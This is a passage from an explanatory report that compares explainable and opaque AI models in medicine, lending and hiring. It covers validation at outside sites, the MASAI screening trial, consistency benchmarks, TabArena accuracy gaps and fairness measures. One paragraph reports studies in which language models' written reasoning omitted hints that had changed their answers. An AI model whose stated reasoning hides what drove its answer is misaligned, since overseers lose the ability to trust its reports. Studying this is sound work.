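Simpler models can fail in the same way. In the heart murmur study, a random forest missed every murmur in one of the outside datasets. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, deep networks had AUCs of about 0.96 for the shortest prediction horizon at one outside site, while logistic regression had an AUC of 0.63. Explainability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer. Its advantage is that a reader can see "taken at Mount Sinai" on a scorecard and object before anyone runs an outside test.

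The same reasoning applies to testing on later dates. A lender might train a model on loans made up to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024, to see whether it stays accurate when interest rates or the mix of applicants change. Such tests are harder than random splits, and Prior Labs acknowledges that conventional networks tuned to each dataset still perform best on the later-date and new-group parts of one full benchmark.

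### Calibration and thresholds

To check a model's calibration at a new site, a tester groups cases by predicted risk and compares each group's predicted risk with its actual rate. A common summary is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, and a higher one means they are too close together. Across the institutions that Zech and colleagues studied, slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4.

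A deployer can often correct the risks without understanding the model. If the disease looks the same at both sites and only its frequency differs, the correction is

new odds = model's odds × (odds of disease at the new site / odds of disease in the training data)

Suppose a model was trained on X-rays of which 34.2 percent showed pneumonia, and it estimates a patient's risk at 50 percent. At a site where the rate is 1 percent, correcting for the difference in rates lowers that estimate to about 1.9 percent. If the images also differ, perhaps because the site uses another type of scanner, this correction is not enough and the deployer needs data on local outcomes.

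Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100. The first version was a logistic regression, which people could have read if Epic had published it, so it was opaque because it was secret. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, which a published list of inputs would have revealed. Doctors tend to order antibiotics once they suspect an infection.

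The second version uses boosted trees and is retrained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 patient encounters recorded after each had installed it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the first version's at every site. But the score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or overload its staff with alerts. Even with the threshold set for each site, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis.

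### MASAI, a randomised trial

Tests on stored records can't show what happens when doctors act on a model's output. The strongest evidence on this comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

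In the AI group, a commercial deep learning system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images, but it did not explain why an examination scored 10. No woman's result depended on the system alone.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

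| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher than with standard reading. The measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI-supported reading therefore narrowly met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count (82 against 93), but a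 difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Breast cancer deaths would settle the question, but measuring them will take many more years.

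The least disputed gain is in staff time. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported reading cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent without a significant rise in false alarms. A country short of breast radiologists has reason enough to adopt a system that is equally safe and requires much less work, and many Swedish regions have begun to do so.

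The trial tested the whole procedure, including the reading rule and the radiologists, so its result is weaker evidence for a clinic that wants the AI to clear low-risk scans with no human reader. It is also weaker evidence for a clinic with different mammography machines, because the trial used machines from a single manufacturer (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to select women at high risk after a normal mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. Because the AI had selected both groups, this comparison shows the value of the scan for such women, but not that the AI chose them better than another method would. England began a far larger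 trial in November, with nearly 700,000 women planned over three years (CNA, 2026, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*).

### High averages and unreliable answers

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model succeeds reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The paper tests each of 18 language models six times on every question.

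Their strictest measure is the chance that a model is right on four runs of all four variants, or 16 answers in a row. For one question with c correct answers in six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83 percent on that question, but only a 5/15, or 33 percent, chance of four correct answers. The score for a family is the product of the four chances.

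The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the strict consistency measure. Small gaps between models also widened on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

Astra's strict score was 92.4 percent. If its errors had been spread evenly at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent would have given a strict score of about 70 percent (0.978¹⁶). The actual score was higher because the errors were concentrated on a few questions that Astra got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs. An employer who runs a language model several times and takes the majority answer would catch many of the occasional errors, but none of the errors that the model repeats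 on every run.

Models fail more often on these questions than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. A deployer such as an employer could still use the method. It could take 200 real applications, make three harmless variants of each by reordering sections or changing the layout, and count how many applicants would get a different decision. If the model is a conventional network that always gives the same output for the same input, the employer would need to test the variants but not repeat the runs.

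### Uncertain cases and monitoring

A deployer can limit the harm from errors by referring the model's least certain cases to a person. Suppose a model misreads 50 of 1,000 scans. If its 200 least certain scans include 35 of those errors, referring them leaves 15 errors in 800 scans and cuts the error rate from 5 to 1.9 percent. If they include only ten of the errors, the rate among the remaining scans stays at 5 percent. The deployer should therefore measure where the errors fall, using data from its own site, because a model can misread images with high confidence when they come from a scanner that was not in its training data.

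Language models' expressions of doubt are a poor basis for referral. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to classify wrong answers, and it labelled only 4 percent as refusals to give a definite answer. Some doubt appeared in 39 percent of the wrong answers examined from Anthropic's models, 14 percent of those from Google's and 7 percent of those from OpenAI's. Nobody classified the correct answers, so even Anthropic's higher figure doesn't show that doubt is a sign of error.

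After a model is released, the outcomes needed to check its accuracy can take years to arrive. A screening programme waits two years to count its interval cancers, and a lender may wait as long for defaults. In the meantime, staff can track the share of cases at each score, how often people overrule the model, and the results of a small random sample that experts review in full. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, although it may have a harmless cause.

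Updates need the same attention. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figure barely changed (44.5 against 45.0 percent). The newer version would send a different set of women to double reading, so a clinic that installs it can't assume that MASAI's results still apply.

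### Do doctors need to know how a system works?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. In his view, what matters to patients is whether a treatment works, so choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts them at risk. He calls a general preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" if there is no evidence of some offsetting benefit.

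Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after watching it make even a small mistake, and more often when they find it opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand may therefore lead to better treatment. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Rudin's argument that the accuracy gap may be small or absent, in which case patients lose little with a simpler model. They think a blanket preference for accuracy could be just as lethal, though they don't want to ban opaque systems.

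The MASAI trial supports London's argument. Radiologists worked with an opaque system, found more cancers and did not reject it. When Hatherley and colleagues wrote, they could point to a lack of evidence that even accurate systems helped patients. That evidence is now much stronger for breast screening, although it does not yet show an effect on deaths.

But the comparison with drugs has limits. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways. A network can change with an update, and the pneumonia detector did worse when only the source of the images changed. Regulators also require trials before a drug goes on sale, while hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model before outside tests showed that it could perform poorly. London's argument justifies relying on a particular version of a model that has passed a trial in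 similar conditions, which few opaque models have done.

The radiologists in MASAI could also check the system's output, because it marked an area that they could examine and judge for themselves. Hatherley and colleagues describe pathologists who use AI in this way, to draw their attention to a region that they then interpret. By contrast, doctors who disagree with a sepsis score of 37 can't tell whether the score reflects something they missed or is a mistake. The case for interpretability is strongest for outputs like this score, which the user can't verify independently. MASAI had no group with an explainable system, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have improved the results further.

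A doctor's sense of which cases are tricky may be a poor guide to where a model will fail. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the kinds of question where humans did worst, and worst where humans did best. Some writers argue that colleagues' minds are opaque too, and that people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, but people have a lifetime's experience of what other people find hard.

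### How far the inside can now be read

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do and how they produce its output. Superposition has been the main obstacle, but two results from late 2026 suggest that it may be less severe than many believed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) finds that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

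If these findings hold for other models, researchers will be better able to identify a model's parts. They will still need to know how the parts combine, and they may have labelled some parts wrongly. Seet and colleagues describe a test, called an interchange intervention, for theories about what the parts do. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of neurons in a credit model represents missed payments. The researcher runs the model on an applicant with missed payments, copies those neurons' values into a run for an applicant without any, and checks whether the prediction changes as the theory implies. A theory that passes many such tests describes what the network computes, rather than merely sounding plausible.

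Builders can also train networks to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could then trace how the models did simple tasks from start to finish. For example, one model closed a quotation in computer code by detecting the opening mark, recording whether it was single or double, and copying that information to where the closing mark belonged. But sparser models were less capable at a given size, and the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Seet and colleagues cite another method, which penalises connections between distant neurons and reduces performance only slightly, but its developers have shown this only on small tasks.

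Anyone can read a language model's written reasoning, but it may omit what influenced the answer or contradict the answer itself. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. Among cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may do better or worse. Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that, of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models, 42 contained a correct step-by-step derivation followed by a different final answer.

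Written reasoning can still reveal problems. If a model rating a job application writes that the applicant's age is a concern, the employer has good reason to investigate. But reasoning that never mentions age is little evidence of whether age affected the rating.

A model is partially explainable when someone can reliably say which inputs matter. Tabular foundation models come closest, more because their columns are named than because anyone can interpret their neurons. A lender can shuffle a column or estimate Shapley values as it would for a random forest, although software can only approximate Shapley values for a deep network. Researchers with full access to an image classifier or language model can now explain some of its parts and how it does some narrow tasks, but not why a particular scan scored 10 or a particular applicant scored 62. Hospitals and employers that can reach a model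 only through a vendor's interface can't use these methods. Such models remain fully opaque to them and to the people they assess, and the case for using one rests on outside tests, trials and monitoring.

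## Measuring how much accuracy explainability costs

A deployer that accepts a fully opaque model takes on outside tests, trials and monitoring in exchange for accuracy. The accuracy gap between opaque and explainable models ranges from nothing to more than ten percentage points, depending on the task. A deployer can estimate the gap from published studies and can also measure it on its own data before choosing.

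### A fair comparison

Suppose a lender wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using an additive model instead of a neural network. It would:

1. set aside test cases before training anything, and decide on the performance measure and the cut-off for refusing a loan;
2. train several explainable models and several of other kinds, since the gap is the distance between the best of each;
3. tune every candidate equally hard, and pick the winners without using the test cases;
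4. run the winners on the same test cases and compare them case by case;
5. work out how many decisions would change and what the changes would cost.

Tuning means trying different settings, such as the number of trees or the penalty for complexity. Builders usually compare settings by cross-validation. They divide the training cases into, say, eight parts, train on seven and check on the eighth, and repeat this until each part has been used for checking. If a team spends a month on its network and an afternoon on its additive model, the difference in accuracy will mostly reflect the difference in effort. If it also picks the best of 40 networks by their test results, part of the best network's score will be due to luck.

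Building a model includes work on the data. Rudin argues that builders who can read a model often notice that an input is missing or badly coded, fix the data and train a better model. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this advantage.

Suppose the lender has 10,000 test cases, and the two winners do as follows:

| | Explainable model right | Explainable model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model right | 8,300 | 300 |
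| Opaque model wrong | 200 | 1,200 |

The opaque model is right on 8,600 cases and the explainable one on 8,500, so the gap is one percentage point. Only the 500 cases on which one model alone is right affect it. If b is the number that only the opaque model gets right, c the number that only the explainable model gets right, and n the number of test cases, then

gap = (b − c) / n

95% margin of error = ±1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

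Here the margin is 1.96 × √499 / 10,000, or 0.44 points, so the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. If the lender had tested each model on a separate sample of 10,000 cases, the margin would have been about one point, so the interval would have started at roughly zero. Comparing the models case by case is more precise because the 9,500 cases on which they do equally well add no noise.

With 1,000 test cases and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the lender could not tell whether the opaque model was better. It would need about 1,900 cases to rule out a gap of zero. For the difference in AUC, the lender can draw 1,000 random samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, recalculate both AUCs on each sample, and use the middle 95 percent of the differences as the interval.

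Switching to the opaque model would change the decision for one applicant in twenty, even though the accuracy gap is only one percentage point. The models give opposite answers in the 500 cases out of 10,000 where only one of them is right. Switching would correct 300 of those decisions and introduce errors in the other 200.

The more accurate model may cost the lender more money. Suppose the 300 cases that only the opaque model gets right are 60 defaulters and 240 people who repay, and the 200 that only the explainable model gets right are 80 defaulters and 120 people who repay. The opaque model catches 20 fewer defaulters and approves 120 more good borrowers. If each default costs €10,000 and each good borrower turned away costs €1,000, the explainable model saves the lender €80,000.

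### Many models can fit equally well

Rudin's main argument against a general trade-off is that, for many problems, a large number of different models are about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model that does nearly as well as the best:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

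F is the collection of models being considered, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error the deployer will tolerate. If the lender's network, with an error of 14 percent, is the best model in F and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F with an error of up to 15 percent, including the explainable one. Rudin reasons that a large set of this kind will often include a model that people can read. A deployer can also search the set for the fairest of several equally accurate models.

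Noise in the outcomes helps explain why these sets can be large. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on later events, such as illness or job loss, that an application form can't include. A complex model might estimate a 10 percent risk of default for one group of applicants and 14 percent for another, while a simple model estimates 12 percent for both. If the lender refuses only applicants with a risk above 50 percent, it approves everyone in the two groups under either model, and both models are wrong about the same defaulters.

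This is a reason to search for an explainable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. A large set can contain no readable model, and the set may be small where the inputs almost fully determine the outcome. Rudin's claim therefore needs evidence from specific tasks.

The best-known example is the CORELS rule list, which fits on a card and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret product that courts use. COMPAS might be a poor product, so this comparison alone doesn't measure the accuracy gap between explainable and opaque models. But Angelino and colleagues also tried random forests and other standard methods, which did about equally well. All of them were right in roughly two-thirds of cases, so much of what determines rearrest is probably missing from the records.

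### Studies that find little or no loss

*AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (Candelon, Martens and colleagues, 2023) compared explainable and opaque models on nearly 100 datasets, covering subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The two kinds of model were similarly accurate on almost 70 percent of the datasets.

A related academic study, *The Non-linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2022), reports a trade-off on 69 percent of 90 datasets, though usually a small one. This is compatible with the previous study's finding if one counts a small loss as a trade-off and the other counts it as similar accuracy. The losses varied widely between datasets, and a few were very large, which is more useful for a deployer to know. Goethals and colleagues could partly explain the differences by how noisy each dataset was and how complex a model it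 required, which fits the argument from Rashomon sets.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model, a newer group of explainable models, with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They searched widely for good settings for each, which took 68,500 training runs. This is a stronger test than a comparison with plain linear models, because additive models can follow curves. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This conclusion describes the general pattern, so explainable models may still be less accurate on a particular dataset.

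These studies assume which models are explainable, but *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with people. Participants tried to predict the output of models for two public policy problems and identify each model's most important input, and they reported how well they felt they understood the model. People sometimes understood the opaque models as well as the explainable ones, and extra information about a model could confuse them.

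A person may therefore misread a model even if they can trace it in principle. A deployer that gives up accuracy for an explainable model should test whether its staff can predict what the model will do. Even so, only an explainable model lets an applicant or an expert adviser check a disputed result exactly.

### TabArena

The strongest evidence of a gap on tabular data comes from *TabArena*, a public benchmark (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They ran 16 methods, including EBMs, and tested most of them with default settings and 200 random settings, using eight-fold cross-validation. They also combined the best versions of each method into an ensemble that averages their predictions.

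| Method | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Average distance from the best error, tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear models | 856 | 882 | 919 | 30.6% |

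Elo is a rating system from chess. Each dataset works like a match between two methods, and the difference in ratings gives the expected win rate:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

RealMLP leads the EBM by 277 points, so it should do better in about 83 percent of comparisons. The EBM should beat linear models in about 90 percent, and it beats random forests more often than not. Since a random forest is harder to follow than an EBM, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as explainability rises.

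An Elo rating gives no credit for the size of a win. A method that is ahead by 0.0001 on every dataset gets the same rating as one that is ahead by 0.1. evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, the guide to a software package for ranking models, therefore treats Elo and distance from the best model as answers to different questions. TabArena calls this distance "improvability":

improvability = (method's error − best error) / method's error × 100%

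The best error is the lowest that any method achieved on that dataset. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. The EBM's 14.4 percent means the best method's error was on average 14.4 percent lower than the EBM's. For example, an EBM with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20. An error 14.4 percent lower is 0.171, which is an AUC of 0.829. The best method would then correctly rank about 29 more out of 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer than the EBM would.

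That figure overstates what a deployer would gain by switching to any single method, because the best method differs from dataset to dataset. Even RealMLP was on average 6.4 percent from the best result. The figure also partly reflects luck, because it uses the lowest of dozens of test results.

### What the average hides

The AUCs for individual datasets are more informative for someone making a decision. The "gap" below is the difference in AUC between the best method of any kind and the better of the linear model and the EBM, both tuned and ensembled.

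| Prediction task | Cases | Linear | EBM | Best of any kind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applications | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.009 |
| Home equity credit | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| Give Me Some Credit (loan default) | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Job changes by data scientists | 19,158 | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.004 |
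| Hospital patients with diabetes | 71,518 | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.008 |
| Use of coupons offered in a car | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.045 |
| Employees' access rights at Amazon | 32,769 | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.032 |

On the four credit datasets, the gap is between 0.002 and 0.009, far below what the 14.4 percent average would suggest. The German credit gap of 0.009 is also smaller than the EBM's typical variation in AUC between data splits (0.023), so a bank with only 1,000 past loans would have trouble detecting it. The gaps for coupons and access rights are much larger. On the access data, the linear model beat the EBM, which is why a deployer should try several explainable models.

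Linear models did noticeably worse than EBMs on some of the credit data. A lender that compared its network with a logistic regression on the credit card data would measure a gap of 0.043, but an EBM would close nearly all of that gap.

The average is high partly because relative error exaggerates differences between methods that are both nearly perfect. On an airline passenger satisfaction dataset, the EBM's AUC was 0.986 and the best method's was 0.996. By the formula, the best method's error is about 70 percent lower, although the AUCs differ by only 0.010. On the German credit dataset, the AUC gap is almost the same, but the best method's error is only 4 percent lower.

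The gap is large for predictions of physical measurements. On a dataset of the noise that aircraft wing sections make in a wind tunnel, the EBM's typical error was 1.9, compared with 1.1 for the best method and 4.7 for the linear model. The inputs nearly determine the noise level, so precise prediction is possible, but the level depends on combinations of inputs that separate curves capture poorly. Such datasets do not fully account for the average, because the EBM's improvability was 14.9 percent on the 38 classification datasets alone, according to early results in the leaderboard files of LennartPurucker's *New LBs*.

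Two features of TabArena limit what it can show about fully explainable models. The EBMs had no cap on their number of terms, and one dataset has more than 1,700 inputs. They were also ensembles, and averaging the predicted probabilities of several EBMs does not generally produce another set of curves that a person can add up. Ensembling made little difference to the EBMs' improvability, which was 15.0 percent with tuning alone. The results therefore give a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy a model loses by having an additive structure, but a model small enough for a person to trace could lose more.

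TabArena also has no dataset on reoffending and little on hiring. Erickson and colleagues excluded data that raised obvious ethical concerns. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves gaps in the evidence on some of the most contested uses of AI.

### Stronger rivals in 2026

The accuracy gap depends on the best model available, so it can grow even if the explainable model stays the same. In September 2026, Prior Labs published new TabArena results that included its foundation model TabPFN-3.5. Tuned and ensembled LightGBM had an improvability of 16.4 percent, up from 8.3 percent the year before. Its training time per 1,000 cases was almost identical in both years' tables, which suggests that the LightGBM results were reused and only the models it was compared with had changed.

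LightGBM's Elo also fell, from 1532 to 1404. Elo ratings depend on which other methods are compared, so the difference between ratings from the two tables is meaningless.

Prior Labs' TabArena tables have no row for the EBM. A June 2026 copy of the leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* gives it an Elo of 1272, compared with 1433 for LightGBM and 1673 for TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5. At those ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM in about 72 percent of comparisons, and TabPFN-3 should beat it in about 91 percent. Codesota attributes the gap of about 160 points between the EBM and LightGBM to the EBM's full interpretability, but the gap doesn't show how much less accurate the EBM is.

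The copy gives no improvability figures, but a rough estimate is possible. LightGBM's earlier improvability of 8.3 percent means that the best error was on average 91.7 percent of LightGBM's. That share has since fallen to 83.6 percent. If the best error fell by the same proportion on every dataset, it is now about 0.91 times what it was (0.836 / 0.917). The same calculation predicts 17.1 percent for XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, and 14.7 percent for RealMLP, compared with published figures of 17.1 and 14.3 percent. For the EBM, it predicts about 22 percent. If the EBM's AUC were 0.80, the best AUC would be about 0.844. The estimate could be well off if the new models improved most on the datasets where EBMs are weakest.

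Results on a dataset of Polish company bankruptcies suggest how much the new models can widen the accuracy gap. In the 2025 results, the EBM had an AUC of 0.964 and the best method 0.981. Prior Labs now reports AUCs above 0.997 and calls the task almost perfectly solved. That is at least 0.033 above the older EBM result, nearly twice the 2025 gap. A bank would want to check whether such a high score reflects something peculiar to the dataset, but it can't assume that the small gaps found on credit data in 2025 still hold.

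Prior Labs sells TabPFN-3.5, so it benefits from results that make older methods look weak. Five of the seven authors of the TabArena benchmark, including Prior Labs founder Frank Hutter, also contributed to the TabPFN-3.5 report. Others can check the results using TabArena's public code and data, but the strongest version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, uses methods the company keeps secret. The free licence for the downloadable model permits internal testing but excludes competitive benchmarking for purchasing decisions. A lender should read the terms before including the model in a comparison of this kind.

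### Why the studies disagree

**Choice of datasets.** Older benchmarks contain many very small datasets, which often can't reveal a gap of one or two points. A study that uses them and counts "no significant difference" as "no loss" will find that explainable models do well. TabArena required at least 500 training cases and left out artificial data, duplicates and tables made from images or text. Erickson and colleagues could date 142 of the datasets they excluded as tiny, and only four of those appeared after 2010.

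**Tuning.** With default settings, EBMs and LightGBM had almost the same Elo in TabArena (1202 and 1206). After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM led by 240 points. A study can therefore find that EBMs win about as often as boosted trees if it uses default settings, but that boosted trees are clearly ahead if it tunes extensively. The right comparison for a deployer is with the model it would build. A small lender with no data science team gains nothing from accuracy that takes hundreds of training runs to reach.

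An EBM looks more accurate when compared with random forests than with the foundation models of 2026. If the explainable model is linear, explainability seems to cause a large loss of accuracy on data with curved relationships. The choice of measure can also change the result. On the home equity data, the EBM loses to the best method, and an Elo rating counts this as a full loss. Yet the best method's error is only 1 percent lower, which would be a tie in a study that counts "similar" results.

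The findings are mostly consistent. On the tabular credit data in TabArena, a well-built additive model usually came within 0.01 AUC of the best model of 2025. On some other tabular tasks the gap was several times larger, and nobody has found a reliable way to identify those tasks without training both kinds of model.

### Later dates and new groups

Most of these comparisons split data into training and test sets at random. After applying its other criteria, TabArena kept 51 datasets and excluded 68 that need a split by date or by group for a fair test. Lending, hiring and medical models often need such a split too, because deployers train them on past cases and use them on future ones.

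An accuracy gap measured on a random split may shrink over time. Suppose the lender's network is right on 86 percent of this year's test cases and its additive model on 85 percent. On next year's loans, the network might fall to 82.5 percent and the additive model to 82.3. This would happen if part of the network's lead came from fine patterns specific to one year, such as a pattern among customers of a shop that has since closed. The lender would then be using an opaque model to get 20 more correct decisions per 10,000.

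The accuracy gap can also be wide at a new site. In the acute kidney injury study, deep networks far outperformed logistic regression at one outside hospital. A simple model can still lose accuracy at a new site if the few inputs it relies on mean something different there.

There is little direct evidence on which outcome is more common. Prior Labs tested models on later dates and new groups but did not include EBMs. Tuned networks kept the lead in those tests, although TabPFN-3.5 matched them on datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Many of the datasets split by date are also large, so the networks' lead may be due more to dataset size than to the passage of time. The results still show that a method's lead on random splits may not carry over to later dates or new groups.

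A deployer can test whether an opaque model's accuracy advantage lasts on its own task by comparing it with a more explainable model on two or more later periods, with both models trained only on earlier data. It should do the same for each site or customer group that it plans to add. If the opaque model is more accurate in one period and less accurate in the next, the deployer has no stable accuracy gain to weigh against the loss of explanation.

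### Images and text

The gap is much larger when the inputs are raw pixels. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared methods for reading handwritten digits. A linear model that gave each pixel a weight got 12 percent of the test images wrong, while LeNet-5, an early deep network, got about 1 percent wrong. Even the linear model was not fully explainable, since its inputs were single pixels. Photographs and medical scans are harder still, because the same object can appear at any position, size or angle.

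Partially explainable models lose much less accuracy. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) trained prototype networks, which explain only part of their process, to recognise bird species. These networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were based on.

For text, the accuracy gap depends on whether individual words carry most of the meaning. In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) correctly classified 91 percent of film reviews as positive or negative using weights for single words and pairs of words. By 2019, XLNet, a large pretrained network, was getting more than 96 percent right. Five points is a modest difference for an easy task, and the simpler model had far too many weights for anyone to trace. Judging whether a job applicant's experience fits a post depends much more on context, so word weights would probably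 be even less accurate by comparison.

An employer with free-text applications can measure a more useful accuracy gap by having a language model rate each application directly and, separately, extract facts for a scorecard. It can then compare both sets of scores with the same applicants' later job performance. If the direct ratings predict better, the employer should look at the applicants whose performance only those ratings predicted correctly. These cases may point to a relevant fact that the scorecard omits, such as experience of running a team, and adding it to the scorecard could close part of the gap.

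## Finding bias and hidden errors at each level

Two models with the same AUC can make their mistakes on different people. A model can also be accurate because it relies on a pattern that holds in the test data but would do harm in use. People find such faults either by reading the model and looking for something that makes no sense or by testing its results separately for each group, and each method finds faults that the other misses. Reading requires a model that someone can follow, whereas testing works at every level of explainability but requires data on outcomes and group membership.

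### Three measures of one lender's decisions

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and that we know who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 600 |
| Approved | 600 | 420 |
| Approved and repaid | 560 | 390 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 140 | 210 |

The **selection-rate ratio** compares groups' approval rates. The lender approves 60 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B, so the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. New York's auditors calculate the same figure for hiring tools and call it an impact ratio. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rule that no group's acceptance rate should be less than 80 percent of the highest group's. This lender would fail that test with its ratio of 0.70. But even a lender that approved exactly the people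 who would repay would have a ratio of only 0.86 (600 / 700), because the groups differ in how many would repay.

The **error-rate difference** allows for this by comparing people with the same outcome. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 80 percent of group A (560 / 700) and 65 percent of group B (390 / 600). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points.

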